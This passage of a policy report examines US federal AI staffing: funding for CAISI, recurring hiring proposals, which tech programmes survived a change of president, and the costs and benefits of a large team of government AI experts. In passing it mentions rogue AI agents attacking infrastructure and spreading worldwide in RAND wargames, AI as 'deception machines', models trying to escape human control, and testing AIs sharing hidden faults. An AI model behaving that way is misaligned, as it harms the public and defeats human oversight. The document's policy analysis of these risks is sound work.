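| Withdrawn House amendment | $100 million | 200 |

The House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has made the most progress, with the House science committee approving it unanimously in June 2026. It would write CAISI into law, authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename the office again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Because CAISI's loan money lasts only two years, the increase in funding would be modest at first and larger once the loan ran out. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

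Few people involved seem to think $20 million is the right amount. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, said it was too little for the duties the bill gives CAISI. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

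Transformer attributes the low number to a House rule that stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million for CAISI. Its sources said the rule blocked larger amendments before anyone could formally introduce them, but Roll Call describes Obernolte offering one and withdrawing it. Either way, the $20 million reflects what the committee could pass, not an estimate of what testing costs.

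The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew that one too, because the right number wasn't clear. If Congress later raises the funding but leaves the cap in place, CAISI could have money for specialists it isn't allowed to hire.

The $84 million estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a science and technology policy think tank. Its *IFP Update* (2026) credits the estimate to Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis and compares the cost to that of one F-35 fighter jet. Weinbaum and Tellis started from the jobs that the AI Action Plan gives CAISI, which the institute lists as bringing AI experts into government, developing tests and standards, following the whole field and using the findings to shape international standards. A staff of 184 would cost about $457,000 per person, slightly less than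 now, so the proposed increase would come almost entirely from adding staff.

In a later report on AI systems that do AI research, the Institute for Progress called $84 million a minimum and put more weight on what CAISI would be allowed to do. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a cabinet-level or senior White House official, place staff inside AI companies, and pay for some of the companies' safety work, for instance by subsidising computing for their alignment teams.

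Testers who see only finished models learn little about how a company uses AI internally. Placing staff in the companies would solve this problem, and Burnham's principles also allow for independent experts inside the labs. But officials who work beside a company's researchers every day, and help to fund them, might find it harder to write a damning report about the company. The Institute for Progress would need to separate the people who help a company from those who judge it.

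Authorising CAISI in law is a separate question from funding it. Mahmood, from the America First Policy Institute, wants Congress to authorise it partly so that a future administration can't use it for diversity programmes. Others worry about the current administration. A law would make it harder for either administration to close the office, and Transformer suggests that the stability could help with recruitment. But a president could still replace the director, and the White House could still keep the results secret unless the law required publication.

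Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a broader bill that would move CAISI out of NIST, authorise $100 million and have CAISI license private auditors of AI models. Committee members have also discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War Department, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote growth, which can conflict with finding faults in a leading industry's products.

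### How much of the gap is staffing?

CAISI probably needs more people. It is supposed to test American and Chinese models, write standards, deal with industry and advise other agencies. The British institute focuses more narrowly on research and serious risks, so the difference in staff per task is larger than the difference in headcount.

But events within CAISI are better evidence than the comparison with Britain, because fewer other things changed. CAISI stopped publishing in 2026 because officials ordered it to, and nobody has suggested that it lacked the staff to write reports. Its tests had little influence on the decision about Anthropic's models because other people were making that decision. With 100 more staff, CAISI could have tested those models more thoroughly, but the White House could have ignored the results just as easily.

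Access to companies is a weaker explanation for Britain's lead. Neither office can force a company to hand over a model, and CAISI has agreements with five of the leading American developers. The US government also has more power over these companies than Britain does, as the export controls showed. But both offices depend on what the companies choose to reveal. Byrne pointed out to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its use of AI.

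Secrecy makes the two institutes harder to compare. CAISI already works with the NSA, and it may have produced excellent classified work that changed decisions without the public knowing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that only a government can properly test some risks, such as whether a model contains classified information and might leak it. If CAISI is doing that well, the British institute's longer list of publications makes the difference between them look larger than it is.

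Without settling the argument over the budget, Congress could ask CAISI, in a closed session if necessary, which problems its staff have found, which of those the companies have fixed, and which tests it has skipped for lack of staff. The list of skipped tests would be a much better basis for a hiring target than the size of the British institute.

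## Why the same proposals keep returning

Congress, two presidents and think tanks with very different politics have asked for much the same things. The table below compares ten documents from 2021 to 2026, starting with NSCAI's final report. The Future of Defense Task Force (2022), a bipartisan group from the House Armed Services Committee, scored progress on recommendations it had made in 2020. President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). The White House released its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) the following year, and President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum in June 2026.

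The other five documents come from outside groups. They include *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026), from the Partnership for Public Service, and *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from Brookings, a think tank well to the left of the America First Policy Institute.

In the table, "education" covers academies, scholarships and training, and "temporary staff" covers reserves, exchanges and fellowships.

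| Document | Hiring | Higher pay | Education | Clearances | Temporary staff | Evidence that earlier versions worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Graduates placed by existing scholarships |
| Future of Defense Task Force, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Laws and orders adopted |
| White House, 2024 memorandum | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
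| White House, 2025 Action Plan | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Institute for Law & AI, 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Interviews and precedents |
| Partnership for Public Service, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Mahmood, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Expressions of interest |
| Brookings, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Job postings and interviews |
| White House, 2026 memorandum | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None |
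| Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Precedents, without results |

All ten proposals recommend temporary or borrowed staff, but only half clearly recommend higher pay. The evidence column contains little, and its best entry may be the oldest, NSCAI's figures on CyberCorps graduates who found government jobs. Mahmood judged that Tech Force's outreach had "largely succeeded" because 35,000 people had expressed interest, though nobody had started work at the time.

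The White House documents of 2024 and 2025 required less than they seemed to. Biden told the main national-security departments and the intelligence agencies to revise their hiring and retention policies "as appropriate" during their regular reviews. The departments and agencies also had to identify financial, organisational and security obstacles, consider scholarships and other ways to attract outside experts, and use all available authorities, including faster clearances. The only deadline in these instructions was 120 days to identify training for existing staff.

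Trump's Action Plan called for a programme to lend data scientists and software engineers quickly from one agency to another. It directed agencies, including CAISI, the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies, to prioritise recruiting leading AI researchers. It also called on the Pentagon to identify the skills it needed and to turn the Senior Military Colleges into centres of AI training. The plan gave no headcount or budget for any of these proposals. Lending staff between agencies does not increase the total number, and by July 2025 agencies had fewer technologists to lend.

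### The need is real and unmet

To check whether agencies lack technical staff, Brookings used job postings, agencies' own lists of their AI systems, and interviews with technologists at eight agencies. Since 2016 the government had posted more than 56,000 technical jobs, and slightly under 3% of the postings mentioned AI. That share rose from zero in 2016 to about 8% in 2024, when agencies posted 318 such jobs. Over roughly the next 15 months, they posted only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

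Meanwhile, agencies' use of AI grew from 710 reported uses in 2023 to more than 3,600 in 2025. For over 85% of the high-impact systems in operation, agencies left out some of the information about risk controls that the White House budget office requires.

This looks like an unmet need, though the data are messy. Some offices listed statistics software such as R or Stata as an AI use, and some recent postings for jobs that promote AI never mention AI. The Pentagon and some intelligence agencies don't have to report their AI uses, so the lists omit many of the agencies that matter most to national-security proposals.

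Contractors helped build 72% of the fully deployed systems whose origins agencies disclosed. Among systems not yet deployed, the split between contractors and in-house teams was roughly even. Agencies may be starting to build more for themselves, which would be progress. Or they may be able to make a prototype but need a contractor to finish it, which would suggest a shortage of engineers. Brookings could not tell which, but thinks agencies need their own long-term experts either way.

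The Partnership for Public Service reached a similar conclusion in January 2026. It described federal AI use as "built on a foundation of sand" because agencies have outdated computer systems and too few technical staff. The Partnership is not neutral, since it trains government officials in AI and its brief also carries the name of Inclusive Abundance, a nonprofit that promotes bringing more technical experts into government.

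Its first recommendation is that Congress require agencies to list the skills and positions they will need to fill over the next two years. It also says Congress gets too little information about talent gaps. One of the groups most convinced that there is a shortage therefore acknowledges that nobody has measured it properly.

Even so, the need is probably real. CNAS (2025), a defence think tank, suggests that it has lasted partly because expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies and the government is trying to catch up. A shortage explains why people keep asking for help, but not why they keep asking for the same kinds of help, or why an administration that wanted technologists began by dismissing so many of them.

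### Does agreement count as evidence?

One could object that the groups in the table are probably right, since they all recommend faster hiring and temporary experts despite having such different politics.

How strongly repeated recommendations support a proposal depends on how independently the reports reached them. Suppose a report is twice as likely to recommend an expert reserve when reserves work as when they don't. Five independent reports in favour would multiply the odds that reserves work by 32. If four of them took the idea from the first without checking it, the five would only double the odds.

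The reports are only partly independent, and many clearly draw on one another. The Future of Defense Task Force cites a letter on immigration from NSCAI's leaders and a RAND study on pay, and took its scoring system from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists RAND, GAO and a 2019 paper from a Georgetown research centre among its sources. The Institute for Law & AI wrote its report with two other groups, so the three organisations' endorsements of the reserve come from one piece of research.

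The same caution applies within government. A hearing charter from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) notes that many of the 89 recommendations in an earlier House report on AI align with the Action Plan, but the plan could have drawn on that report.

Authors who read earlier reports do drop ideas that look impractical. None of the nine later documents, for example, asks for a new national academy. The diagnosis also has better support than the remedies, because Brookings counted job postings and GAO audited agencies. GAO heard doubts about NSCAI's academy from federal technology leaders, and those doubts were more informative than another endorsement would have been.

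### The proposals are cheap to endorse

A more cynical explanation is that these proposals return because they are easy to support and offend nobody. If so, only the inoffensive proposals should survive when a different party takes power.

Trump's Action Plan and memorandum kept Biden's proposals for recruitment and training but included nothing equivalent to his immigration measures. In his memorandum, Biden declared it a national-security priority to make it easier for highly skilled noncitizens to come and work on AI in the United States, and he told officials to look for ways to speed up their visas. Biden had also counted ethics and governance posts among the jobs agencies needed to fill, while Trump asked only for "technical AI talent" in his memorandum.

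Experts were still interested in the visa proposal when it disappeared. Four days before Trump signed his memorandum, the Atlantic Council brief *Building talent and institutional readiness* (Ray, 2026) listed attracting the world's best researchers as one of three requirements for American leadership in AI.

Almost everyone welcomes the measures that remain. *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, from the free-market R Street Institute, described the talent provisions in Biden's memorandum sympathetically. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed Trump's replacement, and Rocco highlighted its hiring measures and reserve in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

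The proposals meet resistance once they become specific. In 2022 the Future of Defense Task Force gave its lowest grade to two of its own ideas: starting security vetting while students are still in graduate school, and bringing private-sector technologists into the Pentagon for tours of duty. It reported that bills to create civilian reserves "face opposition". Congress had left one of them, the Civilian Cyber Security Reserve Act, out of that year's defence act. Ethics watchdogs later complained about managers in Tech Force who keep their company shares.

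A reserve is easy to endorse in principle, but creating one means deciding who pays for it and whose conflicts of interest to tolerate. Most of the ten documents leave those decisions to others.

### Congress holds the money

Perhaps the same proposals keep returning because they are directed at agencies, when only Congress can change pay ceilings, ethics laws and budgets. If so, orders to agencies are likely to achieve little, and new laws much more.

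*Growing and Retaining AI Talent for the United States Government* (2018) describes an earlier example. In 2010 Vivek Kundra, the government's chief information officer, published a 25-point plan to reform federal technology. It included dedicated career paths for technology managers. Eight years later, agencies had not fully carried out many of the plan's suggestions, some of which needed support from Congress. The paper advised agencies to develop AI experts internally instead, under a trusted "champion" free to design solutions and to say no.

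Biden's memorandum fits this explanation too. It told agencies to use their existing authorities, which Government Executive noted included direct hire and the Schedule A appointments that OPM had already approved. It could hardly do more, because a president can't raise a legal pay ceiling or appropriate money by memorandum.

Most of the outside groups know that Congress needs to act. The Partnership for Public Service addresses all four of its recommendations to Congress and says that "multiple laws must be updated", partly because agencies still use a pay and classification system designed in the 1940s for clerical work. Mahmood and Americans for Responsible Innovation also want legislation, and Congress has heard this request many times.

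Agencies have also left many of their legal powers unused, and OPM loosened the rules on critical position pay and bonuses without a new law.

Congress's control over money explains the repeated proposals much better than its control over permissions does. According to Brookings, the budget process starts a year and a half before the fiscal year, so agencies have to guess what AI staff and tools they will need long before they can pay for them. The Partnership for Public Service found that the members of Congress who control spending were wary of large investments and wanted to see the value of pilot projects first. That is reasonable, but hardly anyone who has run a hiring programme could give them that evidence.

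### Each new president starts again

Trump's June 2026 memorandum "rescinds and replaces" Biden's October 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance. It accuses previous administrations of "undue bureaucracy". It also directs agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities to recruit AI specialists, and gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to create an AI curriculum. Biden's memorandum had given them 120 days to identify training. Agencies had to bring their policies into line with the new memorandum, whatever they had done in the 19 months since Biden's.

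The hiring programmes show the same pattern. When OPM announced Tech Force, *Trump team plans 'US Tech Force'* (Bogardus, 2025) described it as a "surge in federal tech talent". The Biden administration had called its own hiring drive a "surge" two years earlier.

The officials who ran Biden's surge had hoped the government would not have to start over. In the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *AI Talent Surge Progress Report* (2024), they promised to "institutionalize" better ways of hiring across the government. Direct hire for AI jobs and shared candidate lists remained after they left, but the recruits were much easier to remove. Brookings found that probation can last up to three years in some agencies. It also found that at least a quarter of AI job postings since 2016 dated from 2024 or later, so much of the government's AI staff must have been new when the cuts began.

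Six of the ten documents appeared between November 2025 and June 2026, after the cuts, which is what this explanation would lead one to expect. (Interest in AI of every kind was also growing, so it isn't strong evidence.)

But losses between administrations can't explain every case. Senator Gillibrand gave up on a campus for the digital academy in 2022, with no change of president. The Defense Digital Service had already shrunk well below its 2020 size when nearly all its remaining staff resigned in April 2025. In his second term, Trump's budget office also kept the chief AI officers and the lists of AI uses that agencies already had. His first administration had started those lists in 2020.

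### Programmes count hires, not results

If officials count hires or laws but never check what the new staff achieved, their successors will have little to learn from. Those successors will propose the same designs again and may not know that anyone has tried them.

The Future of Defense Task Force, for example, used a scorecard that gave a recommendation full marks once a law, executive order or other action had fully codified it. By that standard, the government had fully or nearly carried out 14 of 55 recommendations and had at least started on 34 more. The task force gave science and engineering at the military academies a near-perfect grade because cadets take at least a quarter of their courses in technical subjects. The scorecard doesn't include the number of graduates who went on to technical jobs.

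The task force called recruitment and retention a continuing "major barrier" and described many of the efforts to improve them as "scattershot". But its grades could not show why the laws it had counted as progress weren't helping more.

Earlier proposals also seem to have been forgotten. NSCAI published a detailed plan for a civilian reserve in 2020 and recommended one again in its final report in 2021, yet Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described Trump's expert reserve as "novel and untested". The reserve is untested, but if Congress had funded a small version when NSCAI proposed it, OPM would now know how many experts report when called.

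Still, people do learn from visible failures. OPM can exempt Tech Force posts from the staffing limits that worried the technology leaders in GAO's 2021 discussion. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to write the reserve into law because it doubts that one created by presidential order would outlast the president.

A House draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 would go further by requiring some of the Pentagon's civilian purchasing staff to demonstrate their skills, including digital and AI literacy. The department could not accept a completed course or certificate as sufficient proof. It would still define AI literacy itself, however, so the test could be easy.

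Officials have improved the parts of hiring that they measure, such as delays and candidate lists. They rarely measure the work people do once hired, so they can't say whether a more expensive programme would have been worth the money, and Congress has a decent reason not to fund one.

### What survived a change of president

The proposals also differ in ways that might affect whether they last: whether the staff are permanent or temporary, whether they build AI or buy it, whether they work in defence or civilian agencies, and whether the proposal relies on a law or an executive decision. The table shows what happened to eight earlier efforts after January 2025.

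| Programme | Form | Work | Basis | Sector | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Service Academy | Scholarship | Prepares technical staff | Statute | Defence | Still running |
| Critical position pay | Pay rule | Any expert job | Statute | Government-wide | Kept and loosened |
| AI direct hire | Hiring rule | AI jobs | OPM decision | Government-wide | Kept |
| US Digital Corps | Two-year fellowship | Builds | Executive | Civilian | Largest class yet in 2026 |
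| 18F | Standing team | Builds and helps agencies buy | Executive | Civilian | Closed |
| US Digital Service | Standing team | Builds | Executive | Civilian | Became the DOGE service |
| Defense Digital Service | Standing team | Builds | Executive | Defence | Almost all staff resigned |
| CAISI | Standing team | Tests | Executive | Civilian | Kept, but told to stop publishing |

Working for the Pentagon did not protect the Defense Digital Service, even though the hiring freeze had an exception for national security. The type of work doesn't explain much either, because the Digital Corps and 18F both built software for other agencies. No programme for people who mainly buy AI has been through a change of president, so there is no precedent for how the House's plans for purchasing staff would fare in one.

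A statute would probably help the expert reserve last longer, but it would not guarantee the reserve any staff. Both programmes with their own law survived, but one is a scholarship and the other is a pay rule, so neither had employees for a new administration to dismiss. CISA is a better comparison because it has both a statute and a large staff. It survived as an agency but still faced proposals for deep staff cuts.

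Three of the four standing teams closed, lost nearly everyone or changed beyond recognition, while a small two-year programme of junior fellows grew. Brookings argues that the government should invest more in career technologists, because they know how agencies work and keep that knowledge when each group of fellows leaves. That seems right for getting the work done, but the fellowship survived politically better than most of the standing teams did.

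The surviving measures seem to have been inexpensive or to have had few staff of their own to cut. Closing the Digital Corps would have annoyed the many agencies that hosted its fellows. By contrast, 18F and the US Digital Service were visible central teams, and people closely associated the Digital Service with the White House that had created it. Eight cases are too few to prove any of this. Survival is also a weak measure of success, since critical position pay has existed since 1990 but hardly anyone has received it.

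If the pattern holds, Tech Force has a fair chance of outlasting this administration, because its fellows work in many departments, some of which want more of them. The expert reserve has no budget and no known members, so it could end without a future president abolishing it.

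## Whether technical staff help in every AGI future

The proposals also recur because their supporters think a government that understands AI will cope better in any future. This is a good argument for having some experts but a weaker one for having a thousand, and it doesn't show whether Tech Force or a reserve is the right way to find them.

### The case for hiring whatever happens

In September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry and research groups met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), they didn't agree on what AGI was. One speaker described it as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, while another saw advanced systems as "deception machines" that would leave governments in a permanent fog of war. But participants broadly agreed on the value of "no-regrets"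 actions. The Federation later suggested that agencies build their own capacity to test advanced models, offering this for discussion without claiming that every participant supported it.

RAND has come to a similar view by comparing strategies. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) sets out six archetypal strategies and identifies several no-regret steps that could form the basis of a comprehensive one. A RAND newsletter lists "building public-sector AI competence" among the steps that Mazarr expects successful countries to take. But competence is broader than technical talent, since an agency can become more competent by teaching its lawyers and procurement staff about AI, without hiring anyone who could test a model.

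*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the defence think tank CNAS, divides preparedness into three capacities. "Situational awareness" means noticing new AI capabilities and understanding their risks. "Policy agility" means changing the rules quickly when those risks appear, and "incident response" means containing the damage when something goes wrong. The capacities support one another, because officials who see a danger early can write narrower rules and rehearse for the right emergency.

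Egan and colleagues also explain why the government can't leave all this to companies. Companies know less than the government about nuclear weapons or intelligence, and competition gives them a reason to cut corners. In 2024, for example, Google promised to report publicly on what its systems could do. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it took three weeks to publish a brief description and more than a month to publish fuller safety results.

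Technical staff matter most for situational awareness. To change a rule quickly, an agency mainly needs legal authority and a plan, and to contain an incident, it needs the people who run the affected networks. Egan and colleagues therefore recommend contingency plans, regular exercises, reviews after each incident, and more money for CAISI.

The Institute for Progress is concerned with a narrower problem, AI systems that do AI research. It uses five criteria to choose policies while the danger is still uncertain. A measure should:

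- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid putting the more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

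Hiring model testers does well on two of the criteria because it doesn't slow the spread of AI or punish cautious companies. It passes the cost criterion, the low-regret test, only if the staff are useful enough in quiet times to justify their pay. The Institute for Progress thinks they would be, because the government would also understand many other AI risks better. The worry about misuse is harder to dismiss, since an office with staff inside every leading AI company would learn a lot that officials could abuse.

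These groups share some funders, which makes their agreement slightly less convincing. Founders Pledge, a charity, supported both RAND's centre on AGI and the CNAS report, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for the meeting in the Capitol. RAND and CNAS both say donors do not influence their findings.

### What RAND's players couldn't judge

RAND has also tried to find out what officials would need in a crisis. In its two-hour "Day After AGI" exercises, ten to sixteen people usually play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future and unfolds over two turns. Note-takers record what the players wanted to know and which tools and plans they wished they had. Girven, writing for RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year,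 and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

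The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They favoured an assertive response if China had attacked, to deter it from moving on Taiwan, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if an AI agent had gone rogue, and they couldn't do both. They also wanted to know whether the attack was an accident, what the AI was trying to achieve, and which machines they could safely shut down.

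The players therefore asked for a way to analyse AI models quickly. They weren't sure whether government staff should do this or whether agencies should rely on a partnership with AI companies, where most of the talent is. So the exercise supports access to experts more clearly than hiring them. The players used "no-regret" to describe responses that made sense whoever had attacked, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

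In another RAND scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. A US company then says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that over six runs, players had to judge whether the technical claims were true, whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage, and how much time they had left. Players who expected a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

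Government experts could test the company's model and tell the President whether it did what the company said. They would be much less able to predict how long the lead would last, because that also depends on China and on what the armed forces could do with the model.

The exercises have continued since. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten, with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Canada's government has co-hosted a similar event. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios* by the Canadian think tank CIGI, urges governments to start work on the most challenging scenarios immediately.

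This is useful evidence of what people would want in a crisis but weak evidence of what would help them. Players can ask for any capability without paying for it. All nine of RAND's scenarios are crises, so nobody has to decide what to do with a large team of experts when there is no crisis. Of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations, who may value analysis more than most officials do.

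RAND has suggested a better test for future runs, in which it may give players the ability to analyse and attribute the attack quickly. It could start to measure what the experts add by comparing these players' decisions with those of similar groups that lacked this ability.

### Three claims in one

Reports about AI talent often conflate three claims: that some in-house expertise is useful, that more would be better, and that a particular set of programmes would supply it. Mahmood, for instance, describes the government's lack of preparation and within a few lines turns to Tech Force, a reserve and a new hiring authority.

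The claim that some expertise is useful is well supported. RAND's players repeatedly got stuck on technical questions, and Egan and colleagues give plausible reasons not to rely on companies for the answers. Whether more expertise would be better depends on how many experts the government already has and what the next one would do. The Institute for Progress proposes a headcount of 184 for CAISI, but most reports that use the "no-regret" label don't give a number.

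The exercises and the three capacities provide almost no evidence for particular programmes, so the case for each programme has to come from its own record. A member of Congress could agree with everything RAND's players said and vote to give CAISI another 50 testers, but still vote against Tech Force.

### Four futures

According to the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, many proposals for handling AGI fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the government, propose a similar test in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The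 combinations of answers produce eight possible worlds. Sullivan and Feldman argue that policymakers should then ask which policies work in several of these worlds, which could be reversed, and which would do damage if policymakers had guessed wrong.

Four futures cover most of the range.

In the first future, AI companies automate most of their own research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that this will happen by 2028, according to the Institute for Progress, and METR projects in a simple forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The public might then never see the most important models. Government experts placed in the companies could track how far those models were ahead of public ones, how often people still checked the AI's work, and how much computing power went to AI-designed experiments. They could also warn officials if jumps in hacking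 ability as large as the one with Anthropic's Mythos started happening every week.

Without these experts, officials would depend on what the companies chose to tell them. California and New York both have laws on the safety of advanced AI, but neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the attacks by its unreleased models in July. Experts would probably help most in this future, but this is also where they are most likely to arrive too late. If agencies started hiring a large team in December 2026 and took two years, they would finish at about the end of the period in which company leaders expect full automation. CAISI's existing staff, and anyone it could add within months, would matter more than a large hiring programme.

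A second possibility is that the US government brings AGI development under its direct control. A congressional commission has already recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines this scenario. One of the paper's priorities for such a project is to keep assessing how hard it is to align AI systems, which roughly means getting them to pursue the goals their developers intended. Independent experts would do that assessment and tell the President when to slow down. They could also advise on whether to use a single developer, which is easier to keep secure, or several competing ones, which might make faster progress, a choice Sullivan and Feldman think the government would face.

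If the government had no experts of its own, the project's managers would judge their own work while under great pressure to succeed. The project could probably recruit builders quickly, since they would come from the companies along with the computers. Independent critics would be harder to find once the project had hired everyone suitable, so agencies would need them before it started. Participants at the Capitol meeting doubted that such a project would happen, because they thought AI research was too open, too international and too dependent on private companies for the state to run it.

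AI could also stop improving for a long time. Sullivan and Feldman describe a "bounded and jagged" technology, which might be brilliant at mathematics but poor at judgement. Experts would still help agencies choose AI systems, secure them and deal with accidents. They would often be needed if, as Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, damaging incidents may keep happening in a world with many AI agents. Without enough experts, agencies would waste money on bad products and depend on contractors to explain failures, which would be expensive but not catastrophic.

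If AI progress plateaued, the government would have time to hire technical staff and might even gain by waiting. Engineers would be cheaper and easier to recruit if AI companies ran into financial trouble. Agencies might also want different people. They would have less work for specialists in detecting a model's attempts to escape human control, but just as much for ordinary security engineers.

Finally, several rivals could have AI of similar quality. A RAND model of the race suggests that incentives will favour faster development until someone designs ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks. Government experts would test rivals' models, work out who was behind an AI-enabled attack and develop ways to check that other countries kept their promises. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI and the AI industry to coordinate construction of a data centre whose activities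 outsiders could fully verify. Without such tools, each rival would have to guess what the others were doing and would probably assume the worst.

Verification technology could take years to develop, so in this future the government would benefit from hiring technical staff early. Early hiring would be useful even to people who have given up on agreements. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, both of which would require engineers.

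But experts could also make the rivalry worse. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the government should understand AI, plan for contingencies, and look for ways AI might lead to a "wonder weapon". If experts in several countries were looking for such weapons, each country would have more reason to fear the others.

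### What a thousand experts would have to be worth

Experts can do useful work in all four futures, but they may not be worth their cost in every one. Suppose the government employs 1,000 of them at $250,000 each, or $250 million a year. The benefits in the table are invented and cover everything the team achieves, including disasters it helps avoid. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Future | Benefit per year from a full team (invented) | Benefit minus cost per year | Total after four years, if hiring takes two | Total if AGI arrives after two years |
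|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast automation | 1,000 | +750 | +1,250 | −250 |
| Government-led project | 500 | +250 | +250 | −250 |
| Rivals at parity | 600 | +350 | +450 | −250 |
| Long plateau | 100 | −150 | −550 | No AGI |

The two right-hand columns assume that the recruits arrive at a steady rate over two years, so the government spends $250 million on salaries before the team is complete. They also assume that an incomplete team achieves nothing and that the experts' advice stops mattering once AGI arrives. In the four-year column, AGI arrives at the end of the fourth year (except in the plateau), so the complete team works for two years.

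The benefit is positive in every row, but in a plateau the team costs $150 million a year more than it is worth, so hiring 1,000 experts is not a no-regret option on these numbers. It could still be a good bet. If fast automation and a plateau were the only possibilities, a team that already existed would be worth keeping as long as the chance of fast automation was above about 17%. If agencies still had to spend two years hiring the team and AGI arrived after four years, the chance would have to be above about 31%.

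If AGI arrives after two years, no probability is high enough. The government pays $250 million and the team is never ready.

It is too pessimistic to assume that an incomplete team is useless, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If half a team does half as much good as a full one, the fast-automation row for AGI arriving in two years changes from a loss of $250 million to a gain of $750 million. A programme that gets a few people working within months is therefore much safer than one that needs its full staff before it can do anything.

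It's hard to say how long the government has before AGI arrives. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) considers AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or potentially earlier, and defines it as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. The research for the paper ended in November 2025, before the advances of 2026. A team completed by the end of 2028 would be in time for most of that range. Two years is not a pessimistic estimate for hiring, since Tech Force is on course to take about 17 months to bring in 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers.

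A smaller team looks better. If the best 100 of the 1,000 experts provided $60 million of the $100 million yearly benefit in a plateau, they would be worth their $25 million cost. The other 900 would cost $225 million and add only $40 million. Benefits plausibly tail off like this because an agency gains more from its first person who can read a technical report than from its hundredth. With these numbers, hiring 100 experts is a no-regret option, but only the chance of AGI could justify hiring all 1,000.

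### Objections

AI may soon be able to do the experts' work. The Institute for Progress collected evidence on this in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's researchers have found that, given the same amount of time, its models clearly outperform people at speeding up AI training. On an open problem in AI safety, its models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar budget of five to seven days managed 23%. Models also seem to be getting better at choosing which experiments to run, though the evidence is less clear.

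In August the research group Epoch AI did not yet see a recent acceleration in AI's general capabilities, but by late November the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute thought one seemed to be under way. A testing office that opens in 2029 may therefore need fewer people and much more computing power than one that opens today.

The best argument for keeping technical staff even if AI can do the testing is that someone still has to decide what to test and whether to believe the results. The AI doing the testing might come from the company whose model is being tested, or have the same hidden faults as that model. A president would also want advice from a person who could take responsibility for it. This argument seems right, but it supports employing a small number of very good people rather than giving 1,000 people long-term contracts. It also suggests that Congress should let agencies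 move money from salaries to computing.

Government hiring could also take safety researchers away from more useful work. The leading AI companies employ only hundreds of safety and security researchers, so a programme to recruit 1,000 such specialists could hire away the entire field. If AI companies are about to automate their research, researchers who can make the resulting models safer should probably stay in their jobs rather than move to an agency to review software purchases.

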